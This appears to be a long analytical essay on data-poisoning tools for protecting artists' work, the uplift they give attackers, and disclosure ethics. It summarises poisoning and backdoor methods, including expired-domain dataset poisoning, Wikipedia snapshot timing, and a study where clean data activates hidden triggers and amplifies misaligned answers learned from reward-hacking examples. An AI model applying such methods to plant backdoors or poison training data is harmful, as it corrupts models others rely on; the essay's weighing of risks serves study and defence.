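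In Nightshade's own tests, software that compares pictures with their captions missed more than half of the poisoned ones. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the alteration itself. Because the protection tools are public, the researchers could make as many altered pictures as they needed to train a detector. LightShed then estimates what the tool added to a picture and removes it. In tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. One version can recognise the work of several tools.

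If this rate held outside the laboratory, only one poisoned picture in 5,000 would get through. Artists would then need to post about 500,000 altered pictures of dogs to get 100 of them into a model's training data. False alarms would hardly matter to the company, because wrongly discarding 0.01% of a collection of 5 billion pictures would remove only 500,000.

The rate could be lower in practice, where pictures arrive cropped, compressed or altered by a newer version of the tool. LightShed also did poorly when Pleimling and colleagues tried it on Mist. Raters preferred images based on unprotected pictures to images based on LightShed's cleaned ones in more than 85% of comparisons. That test is weak evidence about Nightshade, but it shows that a detector's result for one tool doesn't reliably predict how well it removes another tool's changes.

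A large company could build a filter like LightShed, even though the team shares its own code only for research. Poison then mostly threatens developers who don't check their data, and some of those, such as students and hobbyists, would never have bought a licence.

There is also no good public evidence that any company has changed its conduct because of poison. AI companies have made some changes that artists wanted, but the changes have other likely explanations:

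- In 2025, OpenAI began blocking some requests for pictures in the styles of living artists. The University of Cambridge reports that this followed a public argument over images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The LightShed project page also points out that such blocks don't keep anyone's pictures out of the training data.
- In June 2026, the picture library Getty Images announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. Getty had already taken another developer, Stability AI, to court, as Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, recounts. Litigation is a more obvious reason to negotiate than Nightshade.
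- The promise by several large companies in October 2026 to honour a shared opt-out came after years of lawsuits and new European rules.

Poison might have influenced companies without the public knowing. A company that worries about it has little reason to say so, and buying cleaner data would leave no public trace. But toolmakers who claim that their tools deter companies need more evidence than how often the tools were downloaded. They could set up pairs of similar websites with harmless pictures, state on one site in each pair that its pictures are poisoned, and compare how often crawlers download pictures from each. If crawlers treated both sites alike, at least that kind of warning would not be deterring them. A company's own records of what it filtered or licensed, and why, would be even better evidence.

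### Marking work as off limits

A filter that defeats Nightshade can still give the artist what she wants if the company uses it to exclude her altered pictures from training. LightShed's 99.98% detection accuracy could therefore help her, because a willing company could recognise almost every marked picture, including copies on other people's sites, where her robots.txt file has no effect.

But a company can also use the same software to clean the picture and keep it, so the mark works only if the company intends to respect it. The mark is also unclear, because a company might see the alterations as evidence of an attack rather than as a refusal. A plain notice next to the picture would remove that doubt.

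A company that intends to respect artists' wishes could learn them from a harmless watermark that travels with the picture. Other people could remove the watermark, as they did with most of the schemes in the 2026 tests, but they can remove poison too. Poison does give companies a selfish reason to look for the mark, but that is the deterrence argument, which needs its own evidence. A researcher who only wants to mark pictures should choose the harmless version, because it provides the same benefit without risk to the model's users.

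### The scraping of Cara

Artists still have good reason to want protection. Jingna Zhang, a Singaporean photographer, founded Cara in 2023 so that artists could show their work without feeding it to AI. The site has 1.5 million registered users, and its pages carry "NoAI" tags marking the pictures as off limits to scrapers. People still scraped it three times in ten days in August 2026.

The first scraper, who used the nickname Heft, took about 12 million pictures. Heft called it a "fun project", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) reports that Heft also posted about it in a Reddit group for defenders of AI art. The downloads cost Zhang a few thousand dollars in server fees. Heft later apologised and deleted the collection.

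A copycat followed within days. Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that this person had never scraped a site before and used generative AI to do it. According to 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, the second collection held about 9 million links to pictures, and the third held about 123,000 pictures along with users' names, locations and posts. Hugging Face left the second collection online on the grounds that it contained only links to public pictures.

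Better behaviour by large AI companies would not have prevented any of this, because the scrapers were individuals who ignored a clear refusal. Zhang accepts that the tags won't stop unethical people. Poison might not have deterred the scrapers either, because someone who collects pictures for others to use doesn't train the model it would damage and so has little to lose. A style cloak could have hindered people who later fine-tuned a model on the pictures, at least if they didn't clean them first. But a beginner who can scrape a whole site with AI's help can probably get help with cleaning the pictures too.

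The collection contains only links to pictures on Cara's server, so Cara or the artist can still delete or replace the pictures. This removes part of the second-mover advantage, but only from people who haven't downloaded the pictures yet.

Zhang and Heft are now working on a tool called Lantern. An artist makes a digital fingerprint of each picture, from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Lantern will compare these fingerprints with newly published image collections and send the artist a link when it finds a match. As of 1 September, Zhang and Heft hadn't said when it would open, which collections it would search or how many matches it would miss. Lantern won't stop anyone from training on a picture, and it will miss private collections. But it could give artists evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit, and its mistakes won't damage a model that other people use.

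## Estimating the chance that others will misuse it

A tool that protects artists only slightly can still be worth publishing if it helps attackers even less. How much it helps them depends on what they could have done without it.

### Counterfactual uplift in parts

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with a publication and without it. To estimate it for someone who wants to damage a model, a researcher needs five numbers:

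- *k*, the chance that the attacker would know the method without the publication
- *b*, the chance that an attacker who knows the method can build a working program
- *t*, the chance that the attacker can use a finished program that somebody else built
- *d*₀ and *d*₁, the chance that defenders stop the attack, without the publication and with it

If the researcher publishes both a paper and a finished program, the uplift is

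*u* = *t*(1 − *d*₁) − *kb*(1 − *d*₀)

If the researcher publishes only the paper, the attacker still has to build the program, so *b* replaces *t*.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the program can matter. Suppose *k* is 50%, *b* is 20% and *t* is 80%, and publication raises the defenders' chance of stopping an attack from 20% to 40%. The attacker's chance of success is 8% with no publication, 12% with the paper alone and 48% with the program. The uplift is therefore 4 percentage points from the paper alone and 40 from the program. Publishing the program would make attacks less likely to succeed than with no publication only if defenders then stopped more than 90% of them.

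The formula assumes that the attacker reads the paper and that defenders learn as much from a paper as from a program. The second assumption is doubtful, because LightShed trained its detector on pictures made with the public programs.

Makers of protective tools who argue that companies will soon filter out any misuse must also accept that the same filter will usually catch the pictures artists are trying to protect.

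### Who gains most from a paper

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. Publishing a new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, publishing code helps people who couldn't write their own, and publishing a trained model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train one.

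In 2019, OpenAI held back its larger GPT-2 language models for fear of misuse. Two master's students then published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. But their version showed only that two capable students could rebuild the model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers, because many others have less skill and computing power.

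They also want researchers to ignore two common excuses: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that a paper adds little to what is already public. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

This is reasonable advice about future papers, because otherwise each group could use the other as its excuse. It is less convincing for methods that are already public, since withholding a new paper can't remove them. But many papers can together produce a dangerous method even if each adds little. Reviewers could ask for two estimates, one for the paper and one for the line of research it belongs to.

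### Why AI may differ from software

Vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many users' computers install the patch automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

They expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. A software update can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

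Detection may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers, who built a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that had once evaded its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Large technology companies can probably discover many weaknesses without help, so they may learn less from a publication than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in software. Their comparison leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm.

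Data poisoning falls somewhere between software and locks. A developer can filter new training data without anyone else having to change their habits. But a filter doesn't repair a model that has already been trained on poisoned data, and copies of an open model on people's own computers don't update themselves. Each developer also has to run its own filter. Publication therefore does more to protect large companies than small developers, who may never install a filter.

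### The dispute over public attack tools

Computer security has a much longer record of publishing dual-use programs. Metasploit is a free, open-source collection of techniques for breaking into computers. Mimikatz extracts passwords from the memory of Windows machines. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Companies use all three to test their own defences, and criminals use them too.

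Supporters of public tools say the tools educate defenders and help train new professionals. Critics reply that they save attackers the work of writing their own. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, observed that this argument had gone on for years with very little evidence on either side.

In *The OST map*, Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, describes compiling each public hacking tool with many different settings and recording the resulting patterns of machine code. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. Those add up to 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

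Criminal gangs and state groups both used public tools widely. The most popular ones hid code inside another running program or controlled a computer remotely. Mimikatz was by far the most used tool for moving from one computer to others on the same network. Attackers mostly ignored public programs for stealing credentials, because underground forums offered better ones. They also rarely used programs that required deep understanding to operate, even very capable ones.

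The unpopular tools fit the uplift formula well. A public tool adds little if attackers already have a better one, or if *t* is low because the tool is hard to use. Litvak therefore advised researchers to make their tools more complex, or at least to include odd values that defenders can recognise. For example, Mimikatz can forge a login ticket with a default lifetime of ten years, far longer than normal.

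Even groups that could write their own tools sometimes had a reason to use public ones. The espionage group Turla used Metasploit for its initial break-ins because so many other people use it. If an attack failed, the traces didn't point to Turla. The formula doesn't count this kind of help, since Turla could probably have broken in anyway.

Public code also helped defenders. Intezer found nearly undetected malware from another group, Lazarus, by searching for a public library the group had used. Litvak's study counts the groups that adopted public tools but doesn't measure how many attacks would have failed without them. He told The Daily Swig that hard data on the tools' benefits was still missing, though he questioned how beneficial the full-featured remote-control tools were.

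### When attack code comes out early

Another way to estimate uplift is to compare software flaws by whether somebody published attack code before the vendor released a fix. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* does this with data from nearly 500 organisations. When the code came out before the fix, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took about 10 days longer to fix those flaws, which undermines the argument that early release makes them act faster.

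The 98 days may overstate how much published code helps attackers. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, which announced an earlier volume, notes that published code may help antivirus companies notice attacks rather than help criminals start them. People may also publish code sooner for the flaws that attackers find most attractive.

Most published code doesn't lead directly to attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that attackers never exploit many of the flaws that have public attack code, and that many attacks use unpublished code. How code is packaged seems to matter more than whether it is published. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes the exploit kits that criminals sell to one another. In the years before the paper, most kits contained only three or four attack programs, yet they drove millions of attacks, and criminals typically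 reused the same programs for almost two years. In TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, researchers attribute the popularity of Cobalt Strike and Metasploit partly to their graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which make them easy for beginners to use.

Cobalt Strike shows how much harm a packaged tool can do and how hard it is to withdraw. In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy, meaning one with its licence protection removed, against Ireland's health service. According to Microsoft, they took control of more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, began working together against such copies in 2023. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number in circulation then fell by 80% in two years. In one operation, after a three-year investigation with police from seven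 countries, hosting companies took down 593 of 690 suspicious internet addresses.

Cobalt Strike has become less common in break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found the tool's main component in 28% of the company's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. The campaign can't explain the whole decline, because the figure had already fallen to 15% in 2022. Attackers may have moved to other tools. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) still linked Cobalt Strike to more than half of the attack-tool control servers it found in 2025, though some of those probably belonged to legitimate testers.

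### How far this carries over to poisoning

The security record suggests that a finished poisoning program would probably help attackers more than a paper would, but that they will ignore the program if they have something better or find it hard to use. Nightshade is free and designed for artists rather than programmers, so *t* is presumably high.

Probably far fewer people want to use a poisoning program for harm. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network knows at once that the attack has worked and can demand money the same day. Someone who posts poisoned pictures may wait months for a company to train on them, and may never learn whether it did. Extortion would be difficult without proof of damage. A business could still want to harm a rival, or a state to mislead another country's citizens, but both have quicker methods.

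Misuse would also be harder to notice. Security companies collect malware from computers that attackers have broken into, so Litvak could match it to public code. A poisoned model may just look badly trained. Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed on public image collections, check who posted the altered pictures, and look for clusters aimed at a company's products or a public figure. This could show whether people other than artists use the tools, and for what, but it wouldn't measure damage to models.

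### Activists who poison without the research

Two cases from 2026 show that some people want to feed AI false information. Neither is a documented case of somebody using published poisoning research to damage a trained model.

Poison Fountain, the project that feeds faulty code and text to crawlers, became public about three months after the 250-document backdoor study. The study may have given the project's members the idea, but Futurism's report on the launch doesn't mention the study, and the only earlier poisoning work the report describes is software that artists use to alter their images.

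Even if the study inspired them, it gave them little technical help. Its backdoor depends on a rare trigger phrase, while Poison Fountain's faulty code has to compete with a huge amount of correct code. But the study could have led them to believe that a small group can damage a large model. Such publicity can increase the number of attackers even if it doesn't improve each one's chance of success. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating clearly, in the abstract and the press release, what a small number of documents cannot do.

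In the other case, DuckDuckGo falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies, drawing partly on posts from the Reddit group r/poisonai. Dellinger notes that DuckDuckGo's AI tools rely on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and that Reddit is among the sources popular AI models cite most often.

The case is good evidence of motive, but the AI system probably looked up the activists' posts rather than training on them. The activists only wrote some jokes and posted them on a popular site, so research on poisoning made almost no difference to what they could do.

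A journalist's experiment was almost as easy. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about his fictional success at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots almost certainly looked it up, despite the post's title, because a model that learned it in training would hardly have reached the public within a day.

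Someone who mainly wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood can post a web page and check the result the next day, so a method for poisoning training data gives them less uplift. Posting a page doesn't help an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor or a fault that survives after the page is gone.

### Does publication do more good than harm?

Researchers who publish attacks often write that publication does more good than harm. *Homeopathic Learning*, from November 2026, is a useful test of this defence because it reports that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor, a finding that makes poisoning more effective.

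In the main experiment, the team told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those lists, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

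The paper explains the pattern with a simple statistical model. The share of the hidden trait that the fine-tuned model shows when it sees the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the model resists blaming the trait on the task or on the trigger. With the values the team chose for illustration, 50 and 1,500, *L* is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The clean examples show the model that number lists don't normally go with German, so the name Michael must be what matters.

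An attacker could use this to prepare poisoned data that passes inspection. A company might fine-tune a test model on a suspicious dataset, see nothing wrong, and then mix the data with its own clean examples, which would activate the backdoor. The resulting behavior could be more harmful than unwanted German. In another experiment, the team used examples of an AI cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the test. Diluting these with clean examples raised the rate of malicious or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

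The method has limits that make it less useful to an attacker. In the German experiment, the poisoned lists had to come from the same base model that the team then fine-tuned, so an attacker would need to know which model the victim uses. The experiment didn't work when the clean data was general instruction data, so the victim's own data would have to resemble the poison. The team also used small language models and didn't try the method on pretraining.

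The ethics statement gives two reasons for publishing: the effect can occur naturally, and understanding it can help defenders recognise the risk and check their data better. Both are good reasons, because a company that trains one model on the answers of several specialised models could create such a backdoor by accident, and it now knows to test datasets in combination. The paper also suggests removing the features that reveal which source an example came from, but does not test this.

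However, both reasons concern the benefit of publishing. The statement admits that an attacker could use the method to design poisoning that is hard to detect, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is or how much the public code would help. The decision to publish was probably right, because the method has demanding requirements and developers can act on the warning with little effort. A reviewer should still ask for an estimate of the risk, so that it can be weighed against the benefit.

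To check that their descriptions were complete, the researchers had Claude reproduce every result using only the descriptions and the results. If attackers can do the same, withholding code protects less than it did when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020. In the invented example above, suppose AI help raises *b*, the chance of building a working program, from 20% to 60%. The uplift from publishing the paper alone rises from 4 points to 12. The uplift from publishing both the paper and the finished program falls from 40 points to 24, because more attackers could have built the program without any publication.

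The same defence is weaker for a protective tool, because a successful fix would also remove most of the tool's benefit.

### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can show which estimates matter most. Suppose a researcher has built a new poisoning program for artists. All the numbers here are invented:

- The benefit *B* of publishing it is $200,000, mostly income that artists would otherwise have lost.
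- There is a 5% chance that somebody seriously tries to misuse the method. The program adds 40 percentage points to that person's chance of success, so the added probability of misuse, *p*, is 5% × 40%, or 2%.
- A successful attack does harm *H* of $5 million.

Publishing is worthwhile if the benefit, *B*, is greater than the expected harm, *pH*. Here the expected harm is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, and the benefit is $200,000, so publishing has a net benefit of $100,000. The break-even probability of misuse is *B*/*H*, or 4%. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

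| Change | Benefit minus expected harm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$100,000 | 4% |
| Benefit ten times larger | +$1,900,000 | 40% |
| Benefit ten times smaller | −$80,000 | 0.4% |
| Added probability ten times larger | −$800,000 | 4% |
| Added probability ten times smaller | +$190,000 | 4% |
| Harm ten times larger | −$800,000 | 0.4% |
| Harm ten times smaller | +$190,000 | 40% |

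The original answer is fragile because doubling the probability of misuse or the harm, or halving the benefit, is enough to reach the break-even point. Nobody can currently estimate any of these numbers that precisely for a poisoning tool. Doubts about whether such tools protect artists matter as much here as doubts about attackers.

A middle estimate of the probability can also mislead, because expected harm depends on the average. If the researcher thinks that 0.2% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 10.1% and the expected harm is $505,000, far more than the benefit. An estimate of 2%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, would understate that harm. A small chance of very large harm can similarly raise expected harm well above a middle estimate, so a tool that could plant false medical advice needs a separate calculation from one that makes a model confuse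 dogs with cats.

The researcher should repeat the calculation for each form of release. In the invented example, releasing only the paper gives an uplift of 4 points rather than 40, so the added probability falls to 0.2% and the expected harm to $10,000. Releasing only the paper would then be the better choice if it preserved more than $110,000 of the benefit. It probably wouldn't preserve that much if the tool is meant for artists who don't program.

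Before release, the researcher could roughly estimate *b* by giving the paper to a few programmers who have never worked on poisoning and seeing how many can build a working version, with and without AI help, on a closed copy of a model. The chance that anyone will try is much harder to estimate, and a reviewer should distrust a paper whose conclusion depends on a precise value for it.

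## Telling the affected parties before publication

Publication does less damage if the people who can stop an attack hear about it before the attackers do. Security researchers usually provide this head start through coordinated disclosure, though they have argued for decades about how long it should be. Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw and that everyone except criminals wants it repaired. Both assumptions are doubtful for a tool that protects artists by damaging models.

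### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

Supporters of secrecy argue that most attackers could never find a given flaw themselves, so describing it mainly helps criminals. When the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs publicly picked two famous British locks in 1851, critics similarly complained that he was teaching burglars. The reply was that burglars already knew more about locks than anyone could teach them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall et al., 2025) draws lessons for AI from the security field's long resistance to the idea that hiding how a system works protects it. Few experts now defend secrecy as a system's only protection, but a milder form remains in reward programmes that pay people to report flaws on condition that they stay quiet until the company agrees to publication.

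Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw to everyone at once. It became common in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, largely because vendors ignored private reports. Its supporters argue that publicity forces a vendor to act and lets users switch off the faulty program in the meantime. However, attackers can use the flaw until a fix arrives. Today researchers mostly reserve full disclosure for vendors that refuse to act.

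Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and its deadlines vary. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if criminals are already exploiting the flaw. If the vendor issues a fix in that time, the team usually holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. In July 2025 the team began announcing, as a trial, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls within a week of telling the vendor, but without technical details.

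Kohno, Acar and Loh note in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) that people used to call this practice "responsible disclosure", a name that favours one side's view of what is responsible.

Some evidence suggests that publicity makes vendors release patches faster. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and the Cyentia data on early attack code suggests that publicity doesn't make users install patches any sooner.

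### Why the procedure fits poisoning badly

Data poisoning works because models learn from whatever data their developers train them on, and no patch removes that weakness. Filters help only with new training data.

No single party is responsible for the weakness either. An altered picture may pass through a crawler, a dataset, a download program and a base model before it reaches a hobbyist who fine-tunes a copy. Computer security has had similar cases, such as Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Kohno and colleagues cite them as a case that strained the usual disclosure practice. Researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed to stay silent until 9 January 2018. The news came out several days early, partly because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux. A researcher who warned every developer of image generators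 would face the same risk of a leak, and there would be no patch to release at the end of the wait.

A warning can also defeat a protective tool, because a company that receives a few thousand poisoned pictures can train a detector like LightShed on them. But complete secrecy doesn't help artists, because poison can't deter a company that doesn't know it exists. The maker of a protective tool therefore has reason to announce that the poison exists and what it does to a model, but withhold how to detect it. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor receives all of this information.

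Reviewers may also disagree about whether researchers have to tell anyone. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung et al., 2026) compared 23 security papers with 19 privacy papers. It describes disclosure as effectively required for security papers that find vulnerabilities, but only 4 of the privacy papers reported it. The sample is small, and some researchers may have told the responsible parties without mentioning it. Still, tools such as Fawkes and Glaze belong partly to both fields, so a researcher should explain the choice to disclose or not, rather than assume every reviewer expects the same thing.

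### An implanted device that nobody can repair

Kohno and colleagues devised a case in which researchers must decide whether to warn people about a flaw that nobody can fix. The flaw is in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Patients still use the implant, and new patients still receive it. By assumption, nobody will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the security field nothing new. If the researchers told any large group, such as all the doctors who treat the condition, the public would eventually find out, so they must tell either everyone or no one.

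The device adds ten years to a patient's life. If the researchers publish, some patients may have it removed or refuse it, and others may live in fear of an attack that will never happen. Someone who judges an act by its consequences would therefore stay silent. But someone who starts from duties and rights would publish even if most patients would rather not know, because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies.

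Kohno and colleagues don't choose between these answers. They note that real researchers would have more options, such as involving the US Food and Drug Administration, which could make the decision, or working with doctors on a warning that doesn't cause panic. They add that the argument changes if attacks are possible, because publication that leads to attacks on more patients affects those patients' rights too, so even someone who starts from rights can't ignore the consequences.

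The argument for silence is much weaker for users of a poisoned model. A patient may lose ten years of life by giving up the implant, but someone who learns that an image generator draws dogs badly can easily switch to another. Users of a model that gives medical advice have an even stronger claim to a warning, because they can check its answers elsewhere. Researchers therefore still have a duty to warn users when no repair exists, and the warning should then explain what users can do for themselves.

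Artists whose style cloak no longer works are more like the patients. Nobody can repair the cloaked pictures that forgers have already saved. Some artists may respond to the news by giving up a tool that still hinders lazy imitators, which would be a loss. But artists decide every day what to post, and they can't decide sensibly if they believe the cloak still works. Someone may well exploit the flaw, unlike in the imaginary case. Both ways of reasoning therefore favour telling artists, provided the warning includes what the tool can still do.

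### Buying expired domains to poison a dataset

Coordinated disclosure works well when the flaw is in how people collect data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best example.

Collections such as LAION contain captions and the web addresses of pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Everyone who uses such a collection has to download the pictures, perhaps years later. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names. Anyone can buy an expired name and serve a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is part of the published list.

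For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The table shows how much of several datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Collection | Pictures listed | Share for sale for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
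| LAION-400M | 408 million | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

Older collections tend to contain more expired addresses. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

To test whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They used only pictures from domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a second test, the poison made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

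The download counts come from a live test that harmed nobody. The researchers bought six expired domains per collection and logged the requests, but answered each with a "not found" error. A notice on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

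A second attack targets Wikipedia. AI developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but the program that makes the copies goes through the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits such as bans on abusive accounts. They based the estimate on past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia.

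Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections in the original study and suggested that they publish a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The download program can then throw away any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six collections adopted the fix. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the second weakness before the paper came out. The suggested remedies were to copy articles in random order, or to hold each copy back for a day or so while trusted editors correct it.

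Developers may well leave the hash check off because it can reject many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. A developer who turned on the check would therefore lose more than 60% of the pictures still online. Most of those had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures.

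Private warnings can't reach people who haven't built their datasets yet, which is a good reason to publish even after the current maintainers have responded. Publication evidently doesn't reach everyone either, since three large collections appeared after the paper was public and none of them included hashes.

Artists lose little from this fix. If an artist replaces a picture on her site with a poisoned version after a dataset has listed the original, the hash check discards the poisoned version. She can no longer damage the model this way, but the developer also can't train on her picture unless it has an older copy.

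### Telling the companies that Nightshade targets

The Nightshade team had a harder choice, because the companies that could filter out the poison were the ones it was meant to deter. Shan and colleagues report that Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI knew about the work before "this publication". That probably means the conference version from later in 2024, because the same passage already gives a download count for the program, which came out in January. The paper doesn't say whether the companies heard before the program's release. If they didn't, they had no time to prepare before people could use it.

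An early warning would have done the artists little harm. The researchers could have told companies that the program would soon be released, that training on pictures altered with it would damage a model's handling of chosen concepts, and that they could avoid this by respecting artists' refusals. This would have strengthened the deterrent and let companies review their data before the next training run. The published paper already explained the method, so describing it to companies would have revealed little more. The sensitive part would have been a large set of poisoned examples, which companies could make themselves once the program was public.

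Researchers have a duty to warn an AI company partly because its customers can't filter the training data themselves, so a warning to the company is the main way to protect them. Whether a company that takes pictures without permission has lost its own right to a warning is a separate question. Kohno and colleagues raise a similar question in another of their cases, in which a flaw could expose the names of people who share sexual images without consent.

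The researcher risks a lawsuit. In 2013, Volkswagen obtained an English court order that stopped researchers from publishing a flaw in a car immobiliser, and their paper didn't appear until 2015. Kohno and colleagues consider a company that would sue and wouldn't fix anything. Telling such a company first could leave users with neither a repair nor a warning, which is the worst result for them. A researcher who fears a lawsuit should talk to a lawyer before writing to the company, or send the report through a coordinator such as CERT.

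### When researchers break an artist's tool

When somebody finds a way to remove a style cloak, the roles reverse, so the toolmaker is the vendor and artists are the users who need protection.

The makers of IMPRESS, a removal method from late 2023, sent the Glaze team their paper and code, according to Glaze's website, so the team could test the actual program. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports several limitations that the original paper had missed. Artists therefore got a second opinion based on the same code, whichever team was right about the method.

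Hönig and colleagues also warned the makers of the tools they had defeated. They had already been in touch with the Glaze team, which shared its fine-tuning script when the two groups got different results. The team could not share Glaze's code, so the researchers tested the finished Windows program instead.

The Glaze team thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack before publication and announced version 2.1. It first tested the new version against its own reconstruction of the attack. The researchers then shared their code, which produced better pictures than the reconstruction, and the team added those results to its note. The first tests had therefore made the attack look somewhat weaker than it was. The researchers could have avoided this by sending the code with their first warning.

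The disagreement soon became public. On 27 June 2024, SPY Lab, an ETH Zurich research group that includes several of the critics, argued in a post called "Glazing over security" that the Glaze team's actions "may not be in the best interest of their users". The critics' paper had already urged people to develop alternatives to such tools. In its note, the Glaze team took this as a demand that nobody release an imperfect tool, and promised to be open with artists about the risks.

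Both sides accepted that the critics had given proper notice, but they disagreed about what the toolmaker owes its users afterwards. Version 2.1 couldn't protect pictures that forgers had already saved, but the Glaze team told artists which kinds of art were most exposed, which is more useful than only announcing an update.

This weakness of updates also affects how long a researcher should wait before publishing. If artists post 10,000 pictures a day using the broken version (an invented figure), a 90-day wait would add 900,000 pictures that no later update can protect. Waiting does keep the method from forgers for a while, which is a reason for some delay. But the researcher can get most of the benefits of both early warning and delay by quickly telling artists that the tool has a serious weakness and publishing the method a few weeks later. Project Zero's 2025 trial takes much the same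 approach to software.

For *GLEAN* (2024), Kim and Woo trained a model on 100,000 computer-generated pictures that they had treated with Glaze. The model learned to predict the cloak that Glaze adds to a picture so that the cloak could be subtracted. Kim and Woo contacted the Glaze team several times about the work and got no reply, so they decided not to publish their code until they heard back.

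Their caution is understandable, but an open-ended wait lets a toolmaker block the code's release by not answering. The wait also protected artists only partly, since the paper describes the model and its training in enough detail to help a skilled reader rebuild it. Even when a toolmaker has been told about an attack, its users may not find out. Glaze's website lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one from Hönig and colleagues, so an artist who relies on that page won't learn about GLEAN or LightShed.

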